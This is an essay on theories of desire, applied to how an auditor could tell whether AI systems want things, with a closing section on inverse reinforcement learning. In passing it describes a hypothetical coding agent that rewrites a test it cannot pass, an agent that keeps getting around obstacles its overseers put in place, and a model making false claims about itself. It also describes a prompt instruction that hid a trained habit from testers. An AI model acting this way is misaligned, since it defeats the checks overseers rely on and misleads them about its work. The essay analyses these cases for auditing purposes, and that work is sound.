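Warren Quinn imagined a man in a strange state that makes him try to turn on a radio whenever he sees that it is off. He does not want to hear music, news or anything else. Döring and Eker quote the case in Lauria and Deonna's collection because it has persuaded many philosophers that desire involves more than a disposition to act. Quinn thought that the state does not make the man's behaviour intelligible, even to the man himself, unless he sees something good about a radio being on. Philosophers who tie desire to value go further and conclude that he has no genuine desire.

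The belief-mediated version implies that Quinn's man wants the radios on, because his behaviour, unlike the stutter, depends on his beliefs about how to turn them on. If he learned that the switch was at the back, he would presumably reach behind the radio. Someone could therefore accept Quinn's point about intelligibility and still say that the man wants the radios on, though for no reason.

Döring and Eker give an everyday example that makes this easier to accept. During a business meeting, a person remembers a joke that isn't funny and would offend several colleagues. He may want to tell it while seeing nothing good in doing so. Quinn's man is odder, because his state is only the disposition, but it is hard to see why seeing nothing good in the result should rule out his desire when it doesn't rule out the desire to tell the joke.

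An auditor has a practical reason to prefer the belief-mediated version. A man who tries whatever switch he can find will probably also deal with a flat battery or a locked cabinet, and anyone who dismissed his behaviour as a tic would fail to predict that. Similarly, a software agent that keeps finding new ways to the same result will probably get around new obstacles, and the people who have to stop it face the same problem whether or not the result seems good to it.

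### Habits

Habits are much more common than Quinn's strange state. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* rejects the action-based theory mainly because habits and intentions also move people to act, so moving people to act doesn't distinguish desires from them.

Suppose a woman has moved house and, driving home from work, turns toward her old address. She wants to go home and knows that home is the other way. The turn serves nothing she wants, and knowing where she lives doesn't prevent it. The belief-mediated version therefore correctly implies that she doesn't want to go to the old house.

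In his chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection, Schroeder describes an experiment showing that people can form habits without consciously remembering the training. Participants had to learn by trial and error whether arbitrary images predicted "rain" or "shine". People with amnesia improved almost as fast as healthy participants, although they could not consciously recall what had happened. People with Parkinson's disease, which disrupts the signal that builds habits, remembered the trials normally, but their answers stayed close to chance. To an observer who saw only the answers, the people with amnesia would have seemed to remember the pattern, and the people with Parkinson's would have seemed to have forgotten every trial.

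Habits cause more trouble for the function version. Schroeder reports that, on the standard view in neuroscience, habits form when the brain strengthens responses that have led to reward. Papineau allows that a state can acquire its function through learning. On that account, the woman's readiness to turn at the junction has the function of getting her to the old house, because it persisted by getting her there. If having such a function is enough to make a state a desire, she wants to go there after all. A defender of the function version would have to add a condition, perhaps that a desire must work together with beliefs about means, but this would bring back much of the belief-mediated version.

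### What people with tics report

Tics are harder to classify than stutters or habits. A diagnosis of Tourette syndrome requires several motor tics, such as blinking or nodding, and at least one vocal tic, such as sniffing or clearing the throat. The first tic must appear before the age of 18. *Exculpation and Stigma in Tourette Syndrome* (Bervoets, Kampen and Hens, 2022) cites an estimate that about 1 per cent of people have the condition. Fewer than 15 per cent of those diagnosed have the compulsive swearing that many people associate with it.

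Many people with tics feel an uncomfortable sensation build up before a tic, which clinicians call a premonitory urge. Wohlgemuth, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Premonitory urge in tic disorders*, reviewed 155 studies and found that estimates of how many people with tics have these urges range from 37 to 93 per cent. The figure depends partly on age and on how researchers ask. In one group of 122 adolescents and adults, more than 80 per cent agreed with the description "an energy in my body that needs to get out". People tend to notice the urges later than the tics. In another study, people with urges recalled first noticing them at the age of ten on average, about three years after their tics began.

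In one small study, 71 per cent of 28 people with tics believed that their tics were voluntary responses to their urges, as did 67 per cent of 50 people in another. Others would describe their tics very differently. In *When Do People Have an Obligation Not to Tic?*, Masotti and Conway (2024) ask readers to imagine a person with an urge to shout in a public place, who wants to resist but finds the urge overpowering, and who knows that the shout is not intentional.

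Experiments on suppression show that people often have some control over their tics. Conelea, Wellen and colleagues (2018), in *Patterns and Predictors of Tic Suppressibility in Youth With Tic Disorders*, pooled nine studies with 99 children and teenagers. Each participant sat in front of a supposed "tic detector" while an experimenter secretly counted the tics. Participants let their tics happen freely in some periods, and in others they tried to suppress them and earned a token or point for each tic-free interval, usually ten seconds.

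The average frequency fell from 7.6 tics a minute to 2.6, and the median participant cut their tics by 71 per cent. A fifth of participants suppressed at least 90 per cent of their tics, while a tenth showed no real change and seven of the 99 got noticeably worse. The reward seems to matter a good deal. In an early study with only four participants, telling people to suppress their tics reduced them by about 10 per cent, and telling them to and offering a reward reduced them by 76 per cent.

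Not every experiment has found that trying to suppress tics reduces them. *Thalamo-frontal functional connectivity patterns in Tourette Syndrome* compared free and suppressed tics in four patients with implanted brain electrodes and found no significant difference in frequency, though a study that small could easily miss one. Researchers also can't rely on asking people how much control they have, because participants' ratings of their ability to stop their tics did not correlate significantly with how well they stopped them in the pooled studies.

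### Schroeder's argument from Tourette syndrome

In 2005, Schroeder used the experience of people with Tourette syndrome to argue against the action-based theory. Philosophers had generally assumed that these people are not responsible for their tics, and he thought most of them had assumed it without knowing what tics are like for those who have them.

1. People with Tourette syndrome often experience their tics as freely chosen, and their tics respond to reasons.
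2. If the action-based theory is true, a tic of this kind comes from a desire, just as other people's chosen actions do.
3. A harmful tic would then be morally on a par with the same behaviour in someone without the condition.
4. It is wrong to treat the two as on a par.
5. Therefore the action-based theory is false.

To support the moral claim, Schroeder compares two people who behave identically. As Bervoets and colleagues summarise it, Sarah's behaviour comes from a failure of inhibition in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, while Dale's is a bad habit from his upbringing. Most people would blame Dale and excuse Sarah.

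Bervoets and colleagues tested a version of this on 221 people, using a classmate who keeps clearing his throat during lessons. Some participants then read that this was a tic that came from how his brain works, and others that it was a habit that came from how he was raised. Among those who read about his brain, average blame fell from 2.67 to 1.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, which was lower than among those who read about his upbringing. This is decent evidence that people make the distinction Schroeder describes, but it doesn't show why they make it. They may have thought that the classmate couldn't help it, which is different from thinking that he didn't want to do it.

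That difference shows that the weakest step in the argument is the move from desire to blame. If a bank clerk hands over the keys because a robber is threatening her child, she acts on a desire to keep her child safe, but hardly anyone would blame her. People can do what they want and still deserve very different amounts of blame. A defender of the action-based theory can therefore agree that it is wrong to treat tics like other actions, and explain this by the pressure the person is under.

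The claim that people choose their tics is also open to doubt, partly because of Schroeder's own later work. In his chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection, he explains that perceptions and thoughts constantly prime the brain for many movements at once. Seeing a friend, for example, may prime a person for both a hug and a handshake. The basal ganglia hold back all of these movements by default, then release some, partly under the influence of a reward signal.

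Schroeder thinks the best current theory is that Tourette syndrome is a failure of this restraint. The person feels a partly restrained movement as an urge, and sometimes the movement occurs without the normal release. He says that people find these urges alien, much as they do movements that a surgeon causes by electrically stimulating the brain.

This supports his conclusion, because a movement that bypasses the normal release doesn't look like the product of a desire. But such a movement isn't chosen either, and refuting the belief-mediated version requires tics that people choose even though they don't come from anything those people want. Tics that people let out on purpose are chosen, but they may come from something those people want.

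### Wanting relief

When people let a tic out on purpose, they may want relief from the urge and have no interest in the tic itself. *From urge to action*, a neuropsychological model of how tics arise, describes a cycle in which the urge builds, the tic reduces it, and the relief makes the tic more likely next time. On this account, tics are at least partly a way of regulating an internal state.

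Patients' reports mostly agree. Wohlgemuth and colleagues found two studies in which 75 and 83 per cent of participants reported relief after a tic. In the second, 88 per cent said the urge grew stronger if something stopped them from carrying out a motor tic.

This gives the belief-mediated version a good answer to Schroeder. A man who shouts to relieve an urge is disposed to do what he believes will relieve it, and he has found that shouting works. He wants to shout only in the way that someone with an itch wants to scratch. This also helps explain the moral difference between him and someone who shouts the same word to insult somebody.

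Relief from an urge does not explain every tic. In one study, 92 per cent of participants had urges, but only 35 per cent had them with all of their tics. Relief can also be delayed. When researchers monitored 11 people second by second, seven reported a stronger urge in the second after a tic, and for six of those seven it declined only four to nine seconds after the tic. A defender of the action-based definition can accept a short delay. Tics without any urge are harder to explain, since there is nothing to relieve, but they are presumably also the ones that people are least likely to experience as chosen, which makes the stutter a better model for them.

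I̶t may seem that the suppression experiments count against this.

Stopping an output for a reward shows that a person wants the reward and has some control over the output, but not whether the output had a purpose before the reward was offered. A child who can hold back most tics to earn a token may therefore not have been producing them on purpose. People can also hold back a cough during a concert, and nobody infers that they normally cough because they want to.

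### Goblins in ChatGPT

Language models also produce words that seem to serve no purpose. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. A larger increase followed with GPT-5.4.

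The habit was concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality whose instructions asked the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as the others did.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs from training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined, the score meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for the outputs with creatures, which nobody had intended. OpenAI applied the score only under the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions rose under those instructions during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Some of the models' own outputs then became training examples,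 which reinforced the habit. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training examples and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same family of tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

The models used goblins in metaphors about whatever the user was already discussing, and did nothing further with them. If the models had wanted to talk about goblins, one would expect them to steer conversations toward folklore or ask users about it, but OpenAI doesn't describe them doing either.

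A desire to be playful is a better explanation, at least under the Nerdy instructions. Those instructions called for playfulness, so mentioning a goblin could have been a means to that end, and a model without goblins might have found another joke. This explanation works less well elsewhere, because GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. The same word may therefore have served a purpose under the Nerdy instructions and been a tic-like output elsewhere, much as some tics may relieve an urge while others serve no such purpose.

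The scoring explains how the models acquired the habit, but the goblins are poor evidence that the models were pursuing high scores. Mentions rose even in samples where the Nerdy score did not apply, so a goblin there could not raise that score. The function version has to distinguish these samples from the Nerdy ones. Under the Nerdy instructions, whatever produced the goblins persisted partly because it raised the score, so raising the score was arguably its function. In other conversations, the goblins look like a by-product.

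OpenAI's remedies also differ in whether they target the disposition or only suppress its expression. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also targeted the disposition itself in training, by removing the score that favoured creatures and filtering creature words out of the data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, this told the model never to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction only hides the habit, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction. An auditor who tested Codex only with the instruction in place could easily conclude that the habit had gone.

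### When to suspect a tic

A coding agent might list the files in its folder after every step, either as a sensible way to check its work or as a tic left over from training. The most useful evidence is how the agent uses the list. If a missing file changes its next step, the listing probably serves some goal. If the agent ignores the missing file and keeps listing the contents of a folder it has just emptied, the listing is more likely to be a tic.

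Blocking the command gives further evidence. An agent that needs the information should look for another way to get it, perhaps by searching for each file by name. An agent with a tic will more likely repeat the blocked command or move on without the information. Similarly, if a model blocked from writing "goblin" writes "gremlin" instead, that is weak evidence of a goal, because the wording is so similar. If it finds a quite different way to amuse the user, it was more likely trying to be amusing.

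An output that appears across unrelated tasks should also raise suspicion that it is a tic, but only if its form stays constant while its results vary. A system that wanted more computing power might seek it during many unrelated tasks, but would probably do so differently each time. The goblins, by contrast, appeared in much the same words as the subject changed. Being able to stop the output with an instruction or a reward does little to distinguish tics from deliberate actions, since both can respond to either.

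The training record can strengthen the suspicion that an output is a tic if it shows that a score favoured a particular word or movement regardless of its effect. Finding a cause in training does not by itself rule out a goal, because a trained system's goals would also come from training. A tic can still be harmful, for example if an agent deletes files out of habit even though doing so serves no goal.

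## What other theories of desire would count as evidence

If people can want things without being ready to act, and be ready to act without wanting anything, an observer needs other evidence of desire. Most rival theories start from some other usual effect of desire, such as enjoying the thought of a thing or noticing whatever bears on it. These theories can be tested on two people. One is so completely paralysed that she can't even try to move, though she still thinks and feels. The other has a stutter, or a tic that comes without any urge. Most of the theories match the intuitions that the first person may want things and that the second doesn't want to stutter, but they do so by making desire depend on something that a log of behaviour doesn't contain.

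### Pleasure and displeasure

On the pleasure-based theory, to want *p* is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that *p* is true, and displeasure in its seeming that *p* is false. Strawson defends the theory partly because of the Weather Watchers, and partly because he thinks no state of mind can be about anything without consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carolyn Morillo has different reasons. She thinks desires must be separate from actions because they explain them. She identifies episodes of pleasure with the release of dopamine by the brain's reward system. Since that release, together with belief, causes action, she concludes that desires are episodes of pleasure.

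On a pleasure-based theory of desire, a paralysed woman can want her daughter to arrive if she would be delighted to learn that she had. The person with the stutter takes no pleasure in stuttering, so doesn't want to stutter. The main difficulty is that pleasure looks more like a result of getting what one wants than like the desire itself. Pleasure and desire also don't always change together. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder argues that pleasure fades more than desire does in mild depression.

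Under the pleasure-based theory, evidence that an AI system has desires must include evidence that it feels pleasure, and the system's own words are poor evidence of that. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, points out that a model trained on human writing would talk about its feelings whether or not it had any. Models also make plainly false claims about themselves. A Claude model that Anthropic had running a small shop in its offices said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. *AI Wellbeing* notes that if the pleasure-based theory is true and AI systems can't be conscious, it seems they can't have desires, however they behave.

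### Seeming good and holding attention

Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie hold that to want *p* is for *p* to appear good, which differs from believing that *p* is good. Someone can believe that a dental appointment is good for them while it doesn't seem good at all, and then they don't want to go. The distinction also protects the theory from an objection by David Lewis. He showed that equating desire with a belief about goodness leads to inconsistencies in a standard form of decision theory, because rational people revise beliefs and desires by different rules.

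The paralysed woman passes this test too. The stutter fails it, and so does Quinn's man who turns on radios, if he sees nothing good in their being on. Rats are an awkward case because they seem to want to get away from cats, but it is doubtful that anything appears good to a rat. If rats can want things without anything appearing good to them, it is unclear why people would need such appearances in order to want things.

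On the theory that to desire something is for it to seem good, asking a language model to rate outcomes would at best reveal its judgements. An auditor would need to find something more like a perception, which can persist even when it conflicts with judgement. In an optical illusion, for example, two lines can look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length. The auditor could persuade a model that an outcome is bad and then look for an internal state that still marks it as attractive. Even then, the state might represent what users tend to approve of rather than goodness.

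On T. M. Scanlon's attention-based theory, someone wants *p* if the thought of *p* keeps occurring to them in a favourable light, so that their attention goes insistently to considerations in favour of *p*. He offers this only as a sufficient condition for desire. It fits the paralysed woman well, since her thoughts can keep returning to her daughter. A stutter without any preceding thought doesn't qualify, but a tic with a strong urge might, if the person keeps seeing the prospect of relief as a reason to let the tic out. According to the encyclopedia, Scanlon picks out too narrow a kind of attention. Katie, who wants Ohio State to win a football game, will also notice news of the game and people talking about it, which are not considerations in favour of Ohio State winning.

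The agents that Park and colleagues built do something similar, because they consult their goals when deciding whether to attend to a new observation. The "attention" mechanism inside a language model is different. It updates the model's representation of each word using the words before it, and it operates on every text, regardless of any desires the model may have. There would be evidence of desire in Scanlon's sense if information relevant to one outcome kept influencing the model's work more than its task warranted.

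### Learning from reward

Schroeder agrees with Morillo that the reward system is the common cause of desire's effects on action, pleasure and attention, but he denies that its activity is pleasure, partly because rats deprived of their reward systems can still enjoy tastes. He thinks the system drives an unconscious kind of learning that strengthens tendencies that have led to reward. On his theory, to want *p* is to use representations of *p* to drive this learning. His theory develops Fred Dretske's idea that desires determine which states of affairs drive such learning.

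On Schroeder's theory, the paralysed woman can want whatever still drives her learning. The theory also fits tics that bring relief, because the relief drives the person's learning and so is what the person wants. It even allows desires in a creature that by its nature can neither move nor feel. Such a creature could want sunny days without enjoying them or being moved to do anything about them, which many philosophers find outlandish. Schroeder replies that the nature of desire is for science to discover, as chemists discovered the nature of water, so the result may surprise us.

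Schroeder's account may attribute desires that are too surprising. The Notre Dame reviewer objects that it makes even the desire for food a mere means. On this account, a hungry child reaching for a roll wants to keep things like blood sugar at their normal levels for its own sake, and wants the roll only to achieve that. An auditor who followed the theory could make a similar mistake and conclude that a trained model wants a high score when it actually pursues something that used to go with a high score.

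### Whether a model with fixed weights can want anything

Developers change a language model's weights during training, partly by making high-scoring outputs more likely, and then usually leave the weights fixed while people use the model. If a state must drive reward-based learning to count as a desire, the model seems to have no desires during use.

The model may not have met the definition during training either. A coding model might get a high score whenever its program passes some tests, but separate software usually runs the tests and computes the score. Schroeder's theory requires the learner's own representation of the outcome to drive the learning. A model that graded its own outputs and learned from the grades might qualify. Otherwise, the part that corresponds to the brain's reward system is outside the model, and the developer disconnects it before release.

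A defender could reply that desire requires only a capacity. Schroeder counts a representation as an intrinsic desire (a desire for something for its own sake) if it has the capacity to keep sending reward signals. People don't lose their desires in dreamless sleep, so perhaps freezing a model's weights masks its desires without removing them.

That depends on what is left inside the model. Suppose it still produced a signal whenever it represented the tests as passing, and that signal would change its weights if someone switched learning back on. The model would then be much like the disconnected agent, and the masking reply would be plausible. But if there is no such signal, a developer who resumes training also has to choose what to reward. The developer could train the same weights to pass the tests or to fail them, so the model's capacity to learn does not amount to a desire to pass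 them.

Models with fixed weights still learn within a conversation. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) report that models often answer better after seeing a few worked examples, and cite a study in which GPT-2's improvement resembled ideal statistical inference. They use this to argue that models can change their beliefs. This evidence would not be enough on Schroeder's theory of desire, because learning from examples need not be learning from reward.

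A closer case is an agent that tries several ways to repair a program, sees one of them pass the tests, and uses that method again. It might be inferring that what worked once will work again, whereas reward-based learning changes a tendency without any such inference. A tester could tell the agent that the tests were faulty and the method never worked. If the agent drops the method at once, it was probably relying on the inference. If it keeps favouring the method, that is some evidence of reward-based learning, though it may only be repeating a pattern in its recent text.

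On Schroeder's theory, then, a typical model with fixed weights probably has no desires, or at most brief ones that end with the conversation. This would be true even of an agent that pursued one outcome for days and got around every obstacle. That is hard to believe. If a woman lost the ability to learn from reward but went on looking after her child with the same care and ingenuity, most people would say that she still wanted the child to be well. Schroeder could say that intentions and habits now move her instead of desires, but an auditor would have just as much reason to worry about a system that acted on intentions.

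### Judging by the whole pattern

For functionalists such as Lewis, a desire is an internal state that plays enough of the usual causal roles, which include prompting action, causing pleasure and directing attention. The theory correctly counts the paralysed woman's state as a desire, since it plays most of these roles, but not the stutter, which plays only one. It also explains how someone too sleepy to do much for a child can care about the child as much as ever, because one effect of a desire can weaken while the desire stays the same.

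The theory's weakness is that "enough" is vague. The Weather Watchers cannot act and AI systems may not feel pleasure, and the theory doesn't specify how much either absence matters. An auditor could still use it to look for a single internal state that affects what the system does, notices and says about an outcome. Park and colleagues' agents have an obvious candidate. *AI Wellbeing* proposes that such an agent's desire for *p* is a sentence in its memory file stating that it desires *p*. An auditor could test this by deleting the sentence about the party and checking whether the agent stopped planning it. If the agent carried on as before, either the sentence was not the desire or there was another copy of it.

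Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has a desire if its behaviour, taken as a whole, makes sense as that of a rational agent with that desire and suitable beliefs. They don't require any particular internal state. Dennett would predict a system's behaviour by working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its needs, perceptions and history, and assuming that it will act rationally on them. If this method predicts well, and no simpler one would do as well, he holds that the system really has those beliefs and desires.

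A tic fails the test because "she stutters on hard consonants" predicts as much as any hypothesis that she wants to stutter. The paralysed woman is a harder case. If she is dehydrated, Dennett's method attributes to her a desire to drink. But Dennett writes, in a passage quoted in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, that only the success of the predictive strategy can confirm that a belief exists. If the same is true of desires, nothing can confirm hers, because she does nothing. An interpretationist can appeal to what she would do if she recovered, but that is the masking reply again, and it doesn't work for the Weather Watchers.

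The usual complaint against interpretationism is that it attributes desires to too many things. Dennett accepts that a thermostat has a very simple desire, but he limits its content. A thermostat can't tell rooms from anything else, so it believes only that something is too something, not that the room is too hot.

| Theory | Can the paralysed woman want things? | Does the person want to stutter? | Evidence needed from an AI system | Could behaviour alone settle it? |
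|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure-based | Yes | No | Pleasure at the outcome | No |
| Good-based | Yes | No | A state in which the outcome appears good | No |
| Attention-based | Yes | No | Attention that keeps returning to reasons for the outcome | Probably not |
| Learning-based | Yes, if the outcome can still drive her learning | No | A representation of the outcome that drives reward-based learning | No |
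| Functionalist | Yes, if enough other effects remain | No | An internal state with enough of desire's usual effects | No |
| Interpretationist | Doubtful | No | Behaviour that the goal predicts better than simpler accounts do | Yes |

The action-based theory belongs with interpretationism in the last column, because an outsider could observe the conditions that either theory sets. On both theories, though, the behaviour that counts includes what the system would do in situations no log covers.

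### Whether language models want anything

*AI Wellbeing* concludes that language-model agents have desires according to every viable interpretationist theory and every viable theory that treats desires as dispositions to act and think. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, also starts from Dennett's theory, chosen to give models the benefit of the doubt, but reaches a very different conclusion.

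Frankish asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, then asked follow-up questions such as whether he was in Rome that day and where a fan should go to see the town. The answers all fitted a belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, and Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted them without attributing that belief. In another trial, the model said Paris. He therefore grants models millions of beliefs, but only one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game, and he describes them as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt". In the chat game, the player receives text from an unknown source and has to produce replies that are cooperative by human standards. Frankish argues that models have no reason to want to inform or persuade anyone, because they have no needs.

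The argument from needs is weaker than it looks. A chess computer has no needs either, yet Frankish says that it wants to play chess, because this is the simplest desire that predicts its moves. If prediction can justify attributing one desire to a system without needs, it can justify attributing others wherever they improve the predictions. Frankish's better argument is that extra desires don't improve predictions of what a chatbot will do. Attributing a richer set of desires to humans is justified because their talk is part of much other behaviour, which those desires help predict.

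Models have since acquired other behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that break a task into parts, edit several files, run tests and revise the plan when it fails. If such an agent rewrote a test that it couldn't pass, we could have predicted this well by assuming that it wanted the test to pass, but not by assuming that it wanted to give cooperative replies.

Goldstein, who also co-wrote *AI Wellbeing*, is more cautious in the paper with Levinstein. They find strong evidence that language models represent the world. For example, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed internal states from which researchers could read the position of the pieces. But they think beliefs and desires also require robust dispositions to act, and they call the evidence for these inconclusive.

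They don't think it matters much that models act mainly through text, since a person who could act only by writing would still have desires. Some of their evidence comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. An earlier ChatGPT model tended to offer more after playing the responder, while a later one did not change its offer. This shows that playing one role can affect how a model plays the other, but it is weak evidence of a goal.

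They worry more about instability. A small change in a prompt can change a model's behaviour a lot, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by many means. They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a new agent with its own desires, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or perhaps one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation. Almost any helpful answer fits a goal of pleasing the user, so the second reply is testable only when pleasing the user and doing the task well require different actions, for instance when the user is proud of a plan that won't work.

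They also note that agents' goals come from users' prompts and that many agents start each session without memories. Neither fact rules out desire on most of the theories above. An employee can want a project to succeed because a manager assigned it, and a person with severe amnesia can want lunch. Conflicts between training, developers' instructions and users' requests are a better reason for doubt, because they may leave an agent without a consistent set of goals.

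Shevlin compares three views: that models are mindless machines, that they only play roles, and that they are minimal agents with simple beliefs and desires. People often defend the first by saying that a model just predicts the next word. Shevlin answers that one process can have correct descriptions at several levels. People can still tell when a room is hot, even if we can completely describe how nerves in their skin respond to heat. He thinks that some mental concepts, such as nausea, depend on the mechanism, but that belief and desire depend on it much less.

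The roleplay view works well for the shop assistant in the blue blazer. But when an actor plays an angry character, the actor's intention to seem angry explains the shouting. If a model only plays a character that wants things, we still need to explain why it plays the part so consistently while searching the web and cooperating with other agents. Shevlin notes that Shanahan and colleagues, who proposed the roleplay framing, recognise this problem. He also cites Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's manuscript *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide* on this point. Shevlin leans toward the third view, in which beliefs and desires come in degrees.

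Lederman and Mahowald (2024) give an earlier and different interpretationist argument in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*. They consider cases in which a model uses a new name to refer to a new thing. A library can't do that, because its books only pass on what their authors meant. Attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to the model would explain its use of the name simply, and interpretationists can do so without supposing that the model is conscious or intelligent. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires intentions of a kind that models can't plausibly have, so the new name would refer to nothing. Both sides accept that the model produced the text, so the text alone doesn't favour either view.

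### Disagreements that more testing could resolve

Frankish, Goldstein and Levinstein could settle much of their dispute by experiment. All three take seriously the idea that the best interpretation of a system's behaviour determines what it wants, so they would have to compare how well different goals predict what agents do when prompts, tools and obstacles change. If one goal kept predicting an agent's behaviour across such changes, Frankish would have to add it to the one desire he already accepts, unless he insisted that desires require needs. If the agent's behaviour changed with every rewording of the prompt, the case for lasting desires would be much weaker.

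No such experiment would persuade someone who accepts the pleasure-based theory and thinks that models feel nothing. *Desire homuncularism*, which builds on a late change of mind by Dennett, holds that a system really cares about something only if its parts have simpler cares of their own. A volunteer club's goals are made up of its members' various motives, so they shift when members join or leave, whereas a stereotypical corporation goes on seeking profit whoever works there. The game-playing program AlphaGo resembles the corporation, and language models may too. The experiments wouldn't persuade someone who holds this view either, because that person could agree with *AI Wellbeing* about everything an agent would do and still deny that it cares.

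Some of the disagreement may be about which kind of wanting matters. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. Quinn's man wants the radios on only in the behavioural sense. That sense is enough for predicting and restraining a system, but genuine attraction matters more to whether the system can be harmed. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* warns against assuming that AI systems could have only behavioural desires. It favours two accounts of genuine desire, and on these any AI system that can have desires at all can have genuine ones.

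## Recovering a reward function from behaviour

An auditor who settles for a behavioural definition of wanting can try to calculate a system's goal from its actions. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for doing this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer picks a reward function and a program learns a policy that earns as much reward as possible. In IRL, an observer starts with the policy, or a log of actions, and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

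Many engineers use IRL only to copy a skill, not to learn what the demonstrator wants. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions its success in guiding self-driving cars through places they have not driven before. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) use it to train language models in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Skalse and Abate (2022) point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for copying, it hardly matters whether the recovered reward is the demonstrator's actual one, as long as the copy performs well. An auditor needs the actual reward, so problems that an engineer can often ignore become serious.

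### From a reward to a policy, and back

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function *R*, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.8, a reward loses a fifth of its value for every step the agent waits. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

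An action's value depends on both its immediate reward and the rewards it leads to later. Researchers write *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) for the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible from then on. Suppose an agent is three steps from a piece of cheese worth 1, the trial ends when it reaches the cheese, and the discount factor γ is 0.8. A step toward the cheese has a *Q*\* of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A step away makes the trip five steps long, which lowers *Q*\* to 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. An optimal policy always takes an action with the highest *Q*\*.

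IRL asks which reward functions would make the observed policy optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave an exact answer for the case where the observer knows the whole policy. The reward function *R* fits the policy π if and only if, for every action *a*,

(*P*π − *P*a)(*I* − γ*P*π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

Here *R* is a list with one reward for each state. *P*π is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy, *P*a is the same table for an agent that always takes action *a*, and *I* is the identity matrix. The product (*I* − γ*P*π)⁻¹*R* gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. The inequality therefore requires that, in every state, the policy's action leads to at least as much expected discounted reward as any other action would.

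If every reward in the list is zero, the left-hand side is also zero, so the inequality holds for any policy. An agent that wants nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another, so the hypothesis that a system wants nothing fits any behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, calls such solutions silly. They are silly if the aim is to train a robot, but an auditor has to consider this one because the system may want nothing.

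A reward function that is zero everywhere is the extreme case of what Ng and Russell call degeneracy, where many reward functions fit the same behaviour. They suggest choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero function, under which all policies do equally well. But the preference for a wide margin is the observer's, and the log contains no evidence that the agent has that much at stake.

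Later methods describe each state by a few features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the kerb, and estimate a weight for each. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pieter Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that a program can imitate an expert if it accumulates the same feature totals as the expert along its route. But many different sets of weights can produce the same totals, so even a perfect imitation does not reveal the expert's priorities.

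### Allowing for mistakes

The optimality requirement is also too strict for agents that make mistakes, such as the seeker, which turns away from the cheese about one time in five. An optimal agent takes two different actions in the same situation only if they are equally good, so an observer who assumes optimality has to conclude that the seeker doesn't care where the cheese is.

The most common repair is the noisy-choice model, which researchers also call Boltzmann rationality. It makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

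*P*(*a* | *s*) = exp(β*Q*\*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β*Q*\*(*s*, *a*′))

*P*(*a* | *s*) is the probability of action *a* in state *s*, exp is the exponential function, and the sum in the denominator runs over every available action *a*′, so the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows its behaviour approaches optimal.

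Each trial in the cheese example ends after one command, so *Q*\* is just the reward where the command leads. If the cheese is worth 1 and the empty place 0, the probability of going toward the cheese is exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1), which equals 0.8 when β is about 1.39. The probability is also 0.8 if the cheese is worth 2 and β is about 0.69. We therefore can't tell from a log of choices whether the agent has a strong desire that it serves unreliably or a weaker one that it serves well.

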